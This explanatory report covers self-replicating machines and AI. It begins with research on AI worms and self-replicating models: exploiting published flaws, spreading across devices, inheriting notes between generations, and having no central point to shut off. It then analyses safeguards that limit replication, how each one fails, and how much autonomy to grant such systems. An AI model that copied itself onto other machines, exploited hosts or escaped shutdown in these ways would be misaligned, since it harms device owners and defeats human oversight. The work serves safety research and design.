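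Not every copy of the worm needed a powerful computer. When the worm captured a host with a suitable chip, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker devices sent their prompts to that host. This lets a large model use a cheap camera or printer. It also means defenders can stop the copies on weak devices from planning new attacks by finding and disconnecting every machine that runs the model.

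The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings and working out attacks from them. A fixed worm could not have exploited these flaws until someone wrote a new version. Machine owners therefore have less time to install a patch after its release, and many were already too slow for fixed worms such as Slammer.

The AI worm spread much more slowly than Slammer. It grew from one machine to about 21 in seven days, which is 4.4 doublings, or an average of one about every day and a half. Early growth may have been faster, since the worm was running out of hosts by the end. If people noticed such a population at 1% of its final size, the remaining 6.6 doublings would take about ten days, compared with less than a minute at Slammer's early rate. People would have time to decide what to do, but removing the copies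 would be harder, because fixing one flaw would leave the others open.

Guan and colleagues call the worm a present capability, which is fair for networks like theirs. They had put exploitable flaws throughout their network, so the threat to real networks depends heavily on what share are equally weak. But the experiment may also understate the threat in other ways, because they left out improvements that would have helped the worm hide, and it used only a small model.

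### Fifteen television boxes

The experiments with Qwen and with Guan's worm needed at least one powerful graphics chip. In the Anthropic report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered whether a population of models could persist on cheap household devices instead. These devices are numerous, often badly protected and rarely watched by their owners.

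One demonstration used 15 unbranded Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. A model processes text through a series of layers, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that each box held two layers of Gemma4-26B, a model with 26 billion weights. Together the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 200-word answer would take about 11 minutes. According to Wallstreetcn, the researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes, so this trial shows only that the hardware can run the model.

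A second trial tested the third stage of replication, getting a copy to run on unfamiliar equipment. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, installed and ran the slightly smaller Llama 3.1 8B on eight of nine types of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips.

The researchers also let each generation leave notes for the next about what had worked. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that this raised the installation success rate from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the fifth generation reached the top figure. Notes allow much faster improvement than random copying errors, because each model starts with what its predecessor learned. The weights never change, so checking that every copy has the original weights would not detect the improvement.

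Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* has the fullest account of the third trial, which came closest to a spreading population. The researchers connected eight simulated Android devices, each with an entry point that required no password. An agent running on GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, had to move from device to device and install a working model on each. It reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the other. No other open model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction.

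GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator of this kind would have no central point to shut off, but in this trial, switching off the GLM-5.2 server would have ended the spread, because the small models it left behind had not shown that they could continue it.

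### The gap between capable models and cheap devices

Whether such a replicator could work depends on the size of the smallest model that can complete every stage and the size of the largest model that the available devices can run. Anthropic calls these the floor and the ceiling and, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, says the floor is still above the ceiling. The television boxes had between 1 and 4 gigabytes of memory, so just storing GLM-5.2 would take more than 250 of them, even at 4 gigabytes each.

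How small a model can replicate depends on the test, though. Qwen3.6-27B, which has about as many weights as the model on the boxes, had already completed the whole sequence in Air and colleagues' experiment in May. But it had easy targets, detailed instructions and a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and nobody has shown a small model replicating on the weak hardware that concerned Zhou and Freeman.

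Speed is another obstacle. Anthropic estimates that, at the rate the boxes achieved, setting up a model would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at the fastest of these rates would take one agent about 6,300 years. Copies would share the work, however. If each group of 15 boxes could set up another group in 71 to 150 hours, one group could grow to two million devices, or about 133,000 groups, in 17 doublings. This would take 7 to 15 weeks if every attempt succeeded and suitable devices were plentiful.

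The groups would also have to survive long enough to reproduce, and splitting a model among devices makes this difficult. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers with Mirai infections, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If devices drop out at a steady rate, these figures imply that the average infection lasts about five and a half days with quarantine and ten days without. But a group of 15 boxes stops working when any one of them drops out, unless another box holds the same layers. The first loss would come after about 9 hours with quarantine, or 17 hours without, long before the group had finished one copy. A replicator like this would need many spare boxes and a way to add them as others failed.

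The combined computing power would be modest. Anthropic estimates that two million devices, about the number in the Kimwolf botnet, could provide as much as 40 H100 chips, which are common in data centres. A criminal could rent that much far more easily. Such a population would be a threat mainly because it would be persistent and have access to people's home networks.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

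Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models (those with up to 30 billion weights) keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. They base the forecast on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability.

As of early December 2026, the forecast still has a few weeks to run. A high score on the index would not settle the question, because two models with the same overall score can differ widely in how well they install software on unfamiliar hardware. In Air and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 made no working copies in 85 attempts, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B made 16 in 48. A direct test would be to repeat the eight-device trial with a small model in charge of installing itself.

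Canal expected the risk to become serious a little later, around the summer of 2027, though he thought Anthropic might know more than he did. Even if the forecast is right, a model with 30 billion weights would be too large for one television box and would run very slowly on a group of them.

### How far the evidence goes

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the team rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that were likely to hold outside the laboratory. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because they had only two studies of it, with conflicting results. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is.

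The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out almost everything Air and colleagues measured. Of the ten models in their table, only Claude Opus 4 is old enough to be covered, and it made two working copies in 36 runs. Guan's worm and Anthropic's trials also used later models, so the review does not cover that evidence either.

Those results show that some open models can replicate when the targets are easy. They are weaker evidence on the reviewers' other concern, whether laboratory results carry over to real networks, because each team chose the flaws in its targets, and in Anthropic's trial the way in was open. Uuk and colleagues recognise that researchers may never be able to get realistic evidence responsibly for the most dangerous abilities. For example, it would be irresponsible to release an AI worm on the Internet to find out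 how far it spreads.

Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear but has several objections to Anthropic's account. He says the eight-device trial did not show full propagation, because an ordinary worm puts a complete copy of itself on each new machine. That criticism of the trial is sound, but it doesn't apply to the Qwen chain, in which every copy had the full weights and software. Bailey thinks a real AI botnet would more likely install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, which resembles the design Guan's worm uses on weak devices.

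He also argues that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its behaviour the way some existing worms do, and he regards the inherited notes as the nearest Anthropic came to this. Guan's results suggest that retraining isn't necessary, because their worm used different attacks on different machines and learned about new flaws without any change to its weights.

Bailey mainly argues that AI will change the economics of attack and defence without making new kinds of attack possible. Attackers could already adapt a worm to a new device, but they had to pay someone to do it. He therefore recommends the usual precautions of installing fixes, isolating devices from one another and using good passwords. These would work against every replicator in these experiments, since all of them needed a weakness to get in. But Conficker still exists, even though owners have had the same advice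 for decades.

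## Designs that limit replication, and where they fail

Software fixes and strong passwords protect a network only if thousands of owners remember to use them. The maker of a replicator can instead build in a limit that stops the machine from copying itself, even when nobody is monitoring it.

The best-known list of such limits is the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, and a second institute completed them in 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, reprint the main points. The central rule is that an artificial replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To ensure this, the drafters suggested making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or part, or on instructions from an outside transmitter. They also suggested termination dates and encrypted blueprints. Freeman Dyson thought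 the rules "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later.

### Counting generations

A generation counter limits how many times a line of machines can reproduce. The simplest version is a number in the machine's description. Each machine gives its copies a number one lower than its own, and a machine with the number zero can't build any. If the first machine starts at ten, and every machine builds two copies and then stops, there will be 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 copies.

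Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, designed a physical counter modelled on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten each time an ordinary human cell divides, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Ellery's machine stores its description in a block of magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells. Before building anything, it physically removes one cell from its own tail, then gives its offspring a tail of the same shortened length. In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he described a copier that always skips the memory cell it starts on. If such a machine kept copying after its tail ran out, its offspring would lose part of their instructions.

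The machine has to shorten its own tail as well as its offspring's because, unlike a dividing cell, it still exists after reproducing. If it shortened only its offspring's tail, a machine with one blank cell left in its own tail could keep building sterile offspring forever.

The rule must also specify whether a machine may reproduce more than once. Freitas and Merkle compare two versions in which machines have two offspring at a time. After two rounds, there are 7 machines if each reproduces only once and 9 if they all continue. After ten rounds, the totals are 2,047 and 59,049. Ellery lets his machines continue, so the population triples every round and reaches about 1.6 million after 13 rounds. For exploring the Galaxy, he suggests 24 rounds, which he says would produce 424 billion machines, but his formula gives 282 billion. The larger figure seems to come from adding the totals after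 every round, which counts older machines repeatedly.

Counters can also fail. Suppose that each copy has a chance *p* of getting a counter that never runs down, and that its descendants inherit the fault. The chance of at least one such escape among *n* copies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table assumes that *p* is one in a million and that each machine builds two copies and then stops.

| Generations allowed | Copies | Chance of an escape |
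|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 65,534 | 6% |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 88% |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | Nearly certain, with about 2.2 million escapes expected |

A counter that is good enough for a small population is too unreliable for a very large one. To keep the risk of an escape at 0.2% over 40 generations, engineers would need a counter that fails about once in a thousand trillion copies. If a line does escape, it keeps growing after the normal machines have stopped, and it needs only 20 more doublings to go from one machine to a million.

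One way to reduce the risk is to build fewer, larger machines. In *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, Sitaker (2016) suggests that the smallest unit that can reproduce should be a metre or more across, instead of the size of a cell. He estimates that this cuts the risk by a factor of about a quadrillion, because far fewer units could go wrong.

Ellery's design has another weak point. A machine that builds two offspring per round needs a second counter to stop it after two. If that counter sticks, the machine can keep building offspring without removing another cell from its tail. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells escape the limit that telomeres impose on cell division. In 85–90% of human tumours, the cells make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and most other tumours lengthen them by another mechanism.

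Ellery's machine would not need the second counter if it removed a cell for every offspring. This simpler design would also be faster if a machine builds its offspring one after the other. It would reach 1.5 million machines in 20 or 21 rounds of one offspring each, whereas Ellery's design takes 13 rounds of two, which last as long as 26 rounds of one.

The termination dates in the Foresight Guidelines limit replication by time instead of by number of generations. A single calendar date for every machine stops the whole population, provided the machines can't reset their clocks. If each machine instead stops a year after it starts, its offspring get a fresh year, and the population can keep growing as long as machines reproduce before they expire.

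### Cutting off the power

A power cutoff can stop existing machines from working, which a counter cannot do. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) describes a field of lunar factories that receive electricity by cable or microwave from one shared solar power supply, so whoever controls the supply can shut a factory down.

Von Tiesenhausen also put a level of management above the individual factories. It would control the rate of growth, end growth at the planned capacity and reprogram any factory whose description had changed. The first factory would keep the supervisory program and pass on only the subordinate ones, so an ordinary replica would not contain the plan for a whole field. Factories that had finished reproducing could dismantle their reproductive machinery and use the parts for production. But he also wanted them to be able to convert production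 machinery back if more growth became necessary, so the limit would depend on the program that made this decision.

The shared power supply has a similar weakness because the factories build it themselves. Each one contributes solar cells, and a factory that kept its cells could run without the shared supply.

If the cutoff works by radio, the designer has to decide what happens when no signal arrives. Copies of the WannaCry worm kept spreading when they got no answer. Freitas and Merkle quote the opposite rule from BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest, which requires a robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second if its remote control stops transmitting. A replicator built this way stops when it gets out of range, but also whenever the transmitter breaks down, which could be dangerous if people depend on what it makes. Someone who can imitate the signal can also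 keep the replicator running.

Cutting the power leaves the machines standing, but self-replication in the NASA study's demonstration would have been easier to undo. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the study's chapter on replication, describes the team's plan for robots that could take one another apart by following their assembly instructions in reverse, provided the designers used bolts instead of glue or welds. One robot would remain and could start again, which the team wanted so that it could repeat the demonstration.

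### Withholding instructions

In a broadcast architecture, the units carry no blueprint and build only while a transmitter sends them instructions. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, where the ribosomes that make proteins have no plans of their own and work from messenger molecules sent from the nucleus. In one experiment, researchers blocked one kind of messenger and reduced production of the corresponding protein by 98%.

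An operator can stop replication by turning off the transmitter, without finding the units. Existing units may continue other work, though, unless they need transmitted instructions for that too.

The design fails if a unit can store the whole broadcast description and replay it, because the unit then no longer needs the transmitter. Even the lunar factory's description, at no more than a trillion bits, would fit on a memory card. Sitaker notes that engineers first suggested broadcasting to make robots smaller, since each would need less memory, but that even a very cheap computer now has plenty. To enforce the limit, the designer has to leave out memory that might be useful for other purposes.

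The design would also fail if a rival or the replicators themselves built a second transmitter. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested did something similar by running its model on captured machines, so no outside party could cut off its access to the model.

### Withholding parts

Vitamin dependence uses a need for imports, like the lunar factory's need for microchips, as a deliberate limit on replication. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben chose two vitamins for a lunar replicator. The first is salt, which would come from Earth because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without it, the machines couldn't make the magnets for their motors, silicone plastics or clear glass. The second is a group of metals, including tungsten and cobalt, which would come from asteroid material at a central site near the lunar south pole. People on Earth could therefore stop replication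 by withholding the salt, and people on the Moon could stop it by withholding the metals.

This kind of limit has an advantage over a counter. A copying error can disable a counter, but it can't create tungsten.

But the machines might find a local source of the withheld material, or an error or redesign might let them use a substitute. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that withholding salt would not work on Mars. Salt is also a weaker limit than metal because it serves partly as a chemical reagent, which their process recycles, so a factory with a reserve could keep running for a while after the last shipment. A central supply point also becomes a bottleneck as the population of machines grows.

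Designers can make replication depend on human work. Sitaker suggests that people could carry buckets of parts between machines, or install a fuse in each finished robot. This limits replication only if the robots can't do the work themselves, unlike those in the NASA team's fuse example.

Sitaker also describes two types of machine that can build only each other. An owner with only one type can make any number of the other, but growth becomes exponential only if both types have the instructions and materials they need at the same time. This protects against an accident at one site, but fails if machines of both types escape together.

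### Blueprints that an error destroys

The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting any blueprint that a replicator carries, so that any copying error would randomise the text. One wrong bit in ordinary machine code may leave a program that still runs with a single instruction changed, but with suitable encryption it turns the whole decrypted blueprint into noise, and the machine can't build anything from it. Many common encryption methods garble only a short block around the error, so the designer has to choose one in which an error in any block garbles all of them.

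Encrypting the blueprint prevents accidental evolution but does not slow growth, since perfect copies multiply just as fast. The protection also depends on the machine copying the encrypted text directly. If the machine decrypts the blueprint and re-encrypts it for its offspring, an error between the two steps will produce a valid blueprint for a different machine.

Encryption offers less protection against people. The machine needs a key to read its own blueprint, so someone who takes it apart may find the key and write a new blueprint. A digital signature is a better defence. The maker signs the blueprint with a secret key that no machine carries, and each machine checks the signature before building. To use a new blueprint, an intruder would then also have to disable the check.

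Ellery and Eiben prefer to correct errors, and suggest storing five copies of each instruction and taking a majority vote. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that the majority is wrong is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁷. They accept that this only slows evolution, because offspring can inherit any error that gets through. A designer could use both methods, correcting errors in the encrypted text first and letting the encryption destroy any blueprint that still contains an error.

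### Stopping when crowded

A replicator could also stop building when it detects too many neighbours. Freitas and Merkle mention that natural populations may do something similar when resources are scarce and a smaller share of individuals breeds. The rule is attractive because each unit can apply it alone, without a signal from its makers or a count of the whole population.

A rule that stops machines from replicating when they have too many neighbours limits their density but not their total number. A limit of one factory per square kilometre would still allow about 38 million factories on the Moon. The rule can also hinder people trying to remove the machines, because when they destroy one, its neighbours build a replacement to fill the gap. A population that has used up its generation counters can't recover in this way.

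Selection also favours units that ignore the rule to stop replicating. In a crowded population where every other unit has stopped, such a unit can take every space that becomes free, and its offspring inherit the fault. A central count, like the one the "worm watcher" kept at Xerox PARC, would catch the faulty unit, but only if whoever is counting can see it.

### Why a second safeguard may not help

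Ellery and Eiben recommend several layers of protection and compare them to the fighters, missiles and guns that defend a naval fleet from aircraft. If two safeguards each fail in one copy in a million and the failures are independent, both fail in only one copy in a trillion. But a single fault can disable both safeguards if they share a component.

The two safeguards don't have to fail in the same copy. A copy with a broken counter passes the fault to all its descendants, and any of them may then lose the second safeguard. Cancer develops in a similar way, as mutations disable one control after another.

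The next table gives the chance that a machine with no working safeguard appears within 20 generations, assuming that machines with only one broken safeguard reproduce at the normal rate.

| Arrangement | Chance of an escape |
|---|---|
| One safeguard | 88% |
| Two safeguards, with 1% of failures disabling both | About 2% |
| Two independent safeguards, with inherited failures | 0.008% |
| Two independent safeguards, with every machine repaired before it builds | 0.0002% |

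If the safeguards share just 1% of their failures, the second becomes hundreds of times less useful. Even the best arrangement in the table would leave an 89% chance of an escape over 40 generations.

One safeguard can easily come to depend on another, as Ellery's last line of defence shows. He proposes storing a computer virus in each machine that would ruin the neural networks controlling the machine if it started a third offspring in one round. He considered setting all the networks' connections to zero, but tiny metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect them. The virus would instead install settings that make a network output its own settings and do little else. However, the virus needs a signal that a third offspring has begun, and if that signal comes from the counter that has failed, the virus will never activate.

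Requiring salt from Earth and keeping a counter in memory is a better combination, because a memory fault that disables the counter doesn't also supply the machines on the Moon with salt. Both limits can still fail together if the person who controls the salt shipments also has access to the program.

A counter that limits the number of machines is well worth having even with a 0.2% chance of failure, as long as its owners also prepare for the failure. Ellery and Eiben warn that "partial control is no control" when people try to steer how machines learn and evolve, and that it may be worse than none because it gives an illusion of safety. This warning goes too far if applied to limits on the number of machines.

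### Limits on the spread of genes

Genetic engineers have faced a similar problem with living replicators. Freitas and Merkle describe a tobacco plant with one gene that stops seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. The plant's own seeds grow normally, but if it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the resulting seeds can't grow. This stops the modified genes from spreading into other crops, though the plant can still multiply by pollinating itself.

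Gene drives are harder to contain because they are designed to spread. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. A few released animals could therefore, in principle, change a whole wild population.

Biologists have proposed self-limiting gene drives, including the "daisy-chain" drive, which is divided into parts. In a chain of three, the first part causes the second to be copied, and the second causes the third to be copied. Nothing causes the first part to be copied, so only half of a carrier's offspring inherit it. If it harms its carriers even slightly, it gradually disappears. The second part then loses its advantage, and later the third does too.

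The three-part chain spreads more slowly than an ordinary drive. Suppose people release 100 animals, each carrier has two surviving offspring, and carriers mate only with wild animals. An ordinary drive doubles its carriers every generation, so there are 102,400 after ten generations. With the chain, there are 5,600 carriers of the third part by then, and only 100 of them still have the first part.

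The chain fails if a rare exchange of DNA lets the last part drive the first, because the resulting loop can spread without limit, like an ordinary gene drive. Designers can make this exchange less likely by giving the parts dissimilar DNA sequences, but it could happen at any birth, so a larger release carries a larger risk.

### Registering AI copies

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes limiting what AI copies can do in the economy. Each AI system would be listed in an independent legal registry and linked to a person or company that answers for it. Software would check an agent's actions against its legal permissions as it acts. The paper defines an agent to include any copy the agent makes of itself, and describes revoking an agent's authority as a "legal kill switch".

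If the registry also recorded each copy's parent, revoking the parent's credentials could automatically revoke those of all its descendants, without anyone having to find the copies first. The credentials would work like a vitamin, because copies need them to deal with banks, suppliers and other companies but can't make valid ones themselves.

Revocation takes away a copy's permission but doesn't stop it from running, so it has no effect on a copy that doesn't need permission. In the tests by Air and colleagues, a registry could have kept the models out of the servers they broke into only if those servers had checked it. A rogue copy might also steal another agent's credentials or register under a false parent. Revoking the wrong parent could stop thousands of useful agents at once.

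Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, but they acknowledge that the system is limited by participants who remain outside it. They also warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability. Registration would therefore help most with copies whose owners intend to obey the law, including any that malfunction.

### Factories whose parts cannot copy themselves

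In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that manufacturers don't need free-living replicators. Early designs for building things atom by atom relied on swarms of tiny self-copying machines, because it would take an enormous number of them to make anything large. Phoenix and Drexler proposed fixing the machines in place inside a factory that might fit on a desk. The factory supplies their power, instructions and materials, so a machine is inert if removed. The machines don't need to move about, digest natural materials or carry a blueprint, which makes the system simpler and more efficient. A manufacturer would therefore have no reason to do the difficult extra work of building something like grey goo.

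Production can still grow quickly inside such a system. Freitas and Merkle describe "exponential assembly", in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number each round. The arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, and growth stops when they have covered both surfaces.

This argument is strong for the tiny machines but weaker for the factories. If a desktop factory can make the parts for another, factories can still multiply, though people have to set up and supply each one. A lunar factory would not need people at every doubling.

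In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler maintains that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks, but says he should have chosen a "less appealingly alliterative term" than "grey goo". He suggests that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wishes he had started describing desktop factories sooner, so that people would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet instead of a swarm. He thinks the fear of runaway accidents distracted people from the greater danger of deliberate misuse, such as making powerful weapons that don't replicate.

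The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication "essentially worthless" as a measure of risk. It compares two imaginary factories that can make the same products. One starts with acetylene gas, makes tiny building blocks and assembles them. The other only assembles ready-made blocks, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. The second could copy itself fairly easily, while the first would need about 100 times as much machinery. Yet a hostile government would gain far more from the first, because that factory can make the blocks and also build the second factory.

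The example shows that a machine can be dangerous without replicating, and that replication from special parts may be fairly harmless. But "worthless" is too strong, at least for accidents. The Slammer worm did little except copy itself, and it disrupted networks because everything it needed was already there. A better measure would combine the ability to replicate with how easily the replicator can find what it needs.

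Safe designs also don't stop a builder who wants a replicator to spread, because he can leave out the counter and choose materials that are available everywhere. Freitas and Merkle point out that a safe version of a technology never prevents someone from making a dangerous one. They cite a journalist's visit in 2004 to an Austrian programmer who had put a virus generator online. A user could name a virus, choose what it should destroy, and create it in a few clicks.

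The Foresight drafters hoped to persuade developers with cheaper insurance and better access to technology, neither of which would deter someone acting in secret. Phoenix and Drexler, like Freitas and Merkle, therefore wanted a legal ban on dangerous replicators. Freitas and Merkle accept that some people would break the law, so they also want early detection and defences prepared in advance. By Freitas's figures, the fastest replicators might be detected less than an hour before it was too late.

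## How much autonomy to give a system with limited programming

A machine's autonomy is the range of decisions it may take without asking anyone. A cap on the number of copies does not set that range for each copy. A program with few rules needs some autonomy if nobody is nearby to run it, but when the machine acts alone, people cannot correct its decisions beforehand.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have treated autonomy as a matter of degree since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten ways to divide work between a person and a computer.

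| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
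| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person |

For a replicator, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, a lunar factory builds replicas only with human approval, so a broken radio link stops the population from growing. At level 6, it builds them unless a human objects, so a broken link removes the only check on growth.

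A single level of autonomy is often too crude for a whole machine, which may be good at measuring but poor at deciding what to do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set the level separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A lunar factory could survey the soil and work out its iron content unsupervised, ask Earth whether to build a replica, and build it alone if Earth agrees.

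*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. It illustrates them with a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises pages when the user wants them |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the user, who can take over any part |
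| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report; the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. An agent that can use only a calculator can have a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching, while a very capable agent can have little if it must consult its user before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

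The "user" in this scheme may be another AI agent. A level 4 agent therefore meets the definition even if its approver is a copy of the same model. In that case no person has checked anything, and the approver may well make the same mistakes as the agent.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of commercial products, but the AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested attacked a closed network for seven days without human help, which fits level 5 well.

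All these scales describe one system and its user, so they can leave out the risk from many copies of a system. The Christmas Tree program of 1987 had almost no autonomy, since a person had to run each copy, yet it overwhelmed IBM's network.

### When it pays to let the machine decide

Economists have a theory of when to delegate, which they developed for managers and employees. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* is an early work on it. In the theory, a principal needs a decision, and an agent knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal can either fix the decision in advance or let the agent choose.

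Suppose a lunar factory has to decide how many tonnes of solar cells to make this year. The right amount, *θ*, depends on site conditions that the factory can measure but its owners on Earth cannot. If the factory makes *a* tonnes, the loss is the square of the error, (*a* − *θ*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

The owners could order the average amount every year. Their expected loss is then *σ*², the variance of *θ*, which measures how much they don't know. If they let the factory decide, it responds to local conditions but always makes *b* tonnes too many, because its program values solar cells a little too highly. The loss is then *b*². Delegation is better if

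*b*² < *σ*²

With a standard deviation of 10 tonnes and a bias of 3, the expected loss is 9 under delegation and 100 under the fixed order. The owners do better with the fixed order only if the factory's bias exceeds 10 tonnes. If its measurements also have random errors with variance *e*², delegation is better only when *b*² + *e*² < *σ*², so a crude program can do worse than the fixed order even if it has no bias.

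The owners can also grant partial autonomy. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a principal who chooses a set of permitted decisions and lets the agent pick from it. They assume that the principal can't pay the agent according to what it decides, which fits a factory that doesn't work for wages. They find that if the two sides' preferences are close enough, the best set is an interval within which the agent chooses freely. Their earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), considers a constant bias and squared losses, as in the factory example, and finds that a threshold is best when the bias is small.

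Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 tonnes, and the factory, if unlimited, always makes 10 tonnes too many. The best limit is then 90 tonnes, because the factory reaches it only when the right amount is between 80 and 100, and 90 is the middle of that range. This limit reduces the expected loss from 100 to about 87, compared with 833 for a fixed order of 50 tonnes. The limit matters more when the bias is large. Unlimited delegation is better than a fixed order only up to a bias of about 29 tonnes, but delegation with the best limit is better up to 50.

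The theory concerns one agent, and extending it to *N* copies can reverse the answer. The following calculation is an illustration, not an established result. Suppose the harm depends on the square of the copies' total error, as it might if they all supplied one market or drew on one network. If each copy decides for itself, they all err by *b* in the same direction. The total error is *Nb*, and the cost is *N*²*b*². Under a fixed rule, some sites get too much and others too little. If the sites' conditions are independent, these errors partly cancel, and the expected cost is only *Nσ*². Delegation therefore pays while

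*N* < *σ*²/*b*²

With *σ*² = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is 100 copies.

| Copies | Cost if each copy decides | Cost of a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The right amount of autonomy can change within the life of a single population. An engineer who tested one copy would find delegation 100 times better than the fixed rule, but at 1,000 copies it is ten times worse, even though the copies themselves haven't changed. The two are equal at 100 copies. A population that starts with one unit would reach that size in under seven years if it doubled annually, and in under a minute at the Slammer worm's early rate.

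This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If each copy's error harms only its own site, the total harm is *Nb*² with delegation and *Nσ*² with the fixed rule, so the number of copies doesn't affect which is better. The fixed rule also looks good partly because its average is assumed to be exactly right. If the people who wrote it misjudged the average by *m*, the harm is *N*²*m*² + *Nσ*², and delegation is better at every population size when *m* is at least as large as *b*. In practice, sites are also not fully independent. With the numbers in the table, a correlation of just 1% between them makes delegation the better choice however many copies there are.

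For a large population, then, the comparison depends on shared errors, which a rule written on Earth can contain just as easily as a machine's judgement can. If the biases in the example differed from copy to copy and averaged zero, the loss from delegation would be only *Nb*², and delegation would be worthwhile at any population size. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that failures become more correlated when people delegate to systems that are too alike. Copies of one program are as alike as delegates can be. That uniformity also makes a bias easier to correct, since one update would fix every copy that accepts it.

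### Where a machine needs more freedom, and where less

The oldest argument for autonomy is the delay in communicating with a distant machine. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A person on Earth can steer a digger on the Moon slowly, but a digger on Mars could fall into a pit before the operator received a picture of it. The undersea engineers had a similar difficulty. Radio hardly penetrates sea water, and sound takes about as long to reach a vehicle two kilometres down as radio takes to reach the Moon. Kowald's space probes would be five light years apart, so a message to the neighbouring star and the reply would take ten years.

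Some decisions are also too fast for people at any distance, such as the five-second trading pause that helped to end the flash crash.

Leaving decisions to people also takes up their attention. Suppose each factory needs one decision an hour and each decision takes a person six minutes. One person could manage ten factories, so a million factories would need 100,000 people on duty at all times, which would cancel much of the advantage of machines that build copies of themselves.

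The case for less autonomy is strongest where people can't undo what the machine does. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an e-mail with sending it, and marking a database entry with deleting the database. They want tighter control over the irreversible act in each pair, even when both acts take equal skill.

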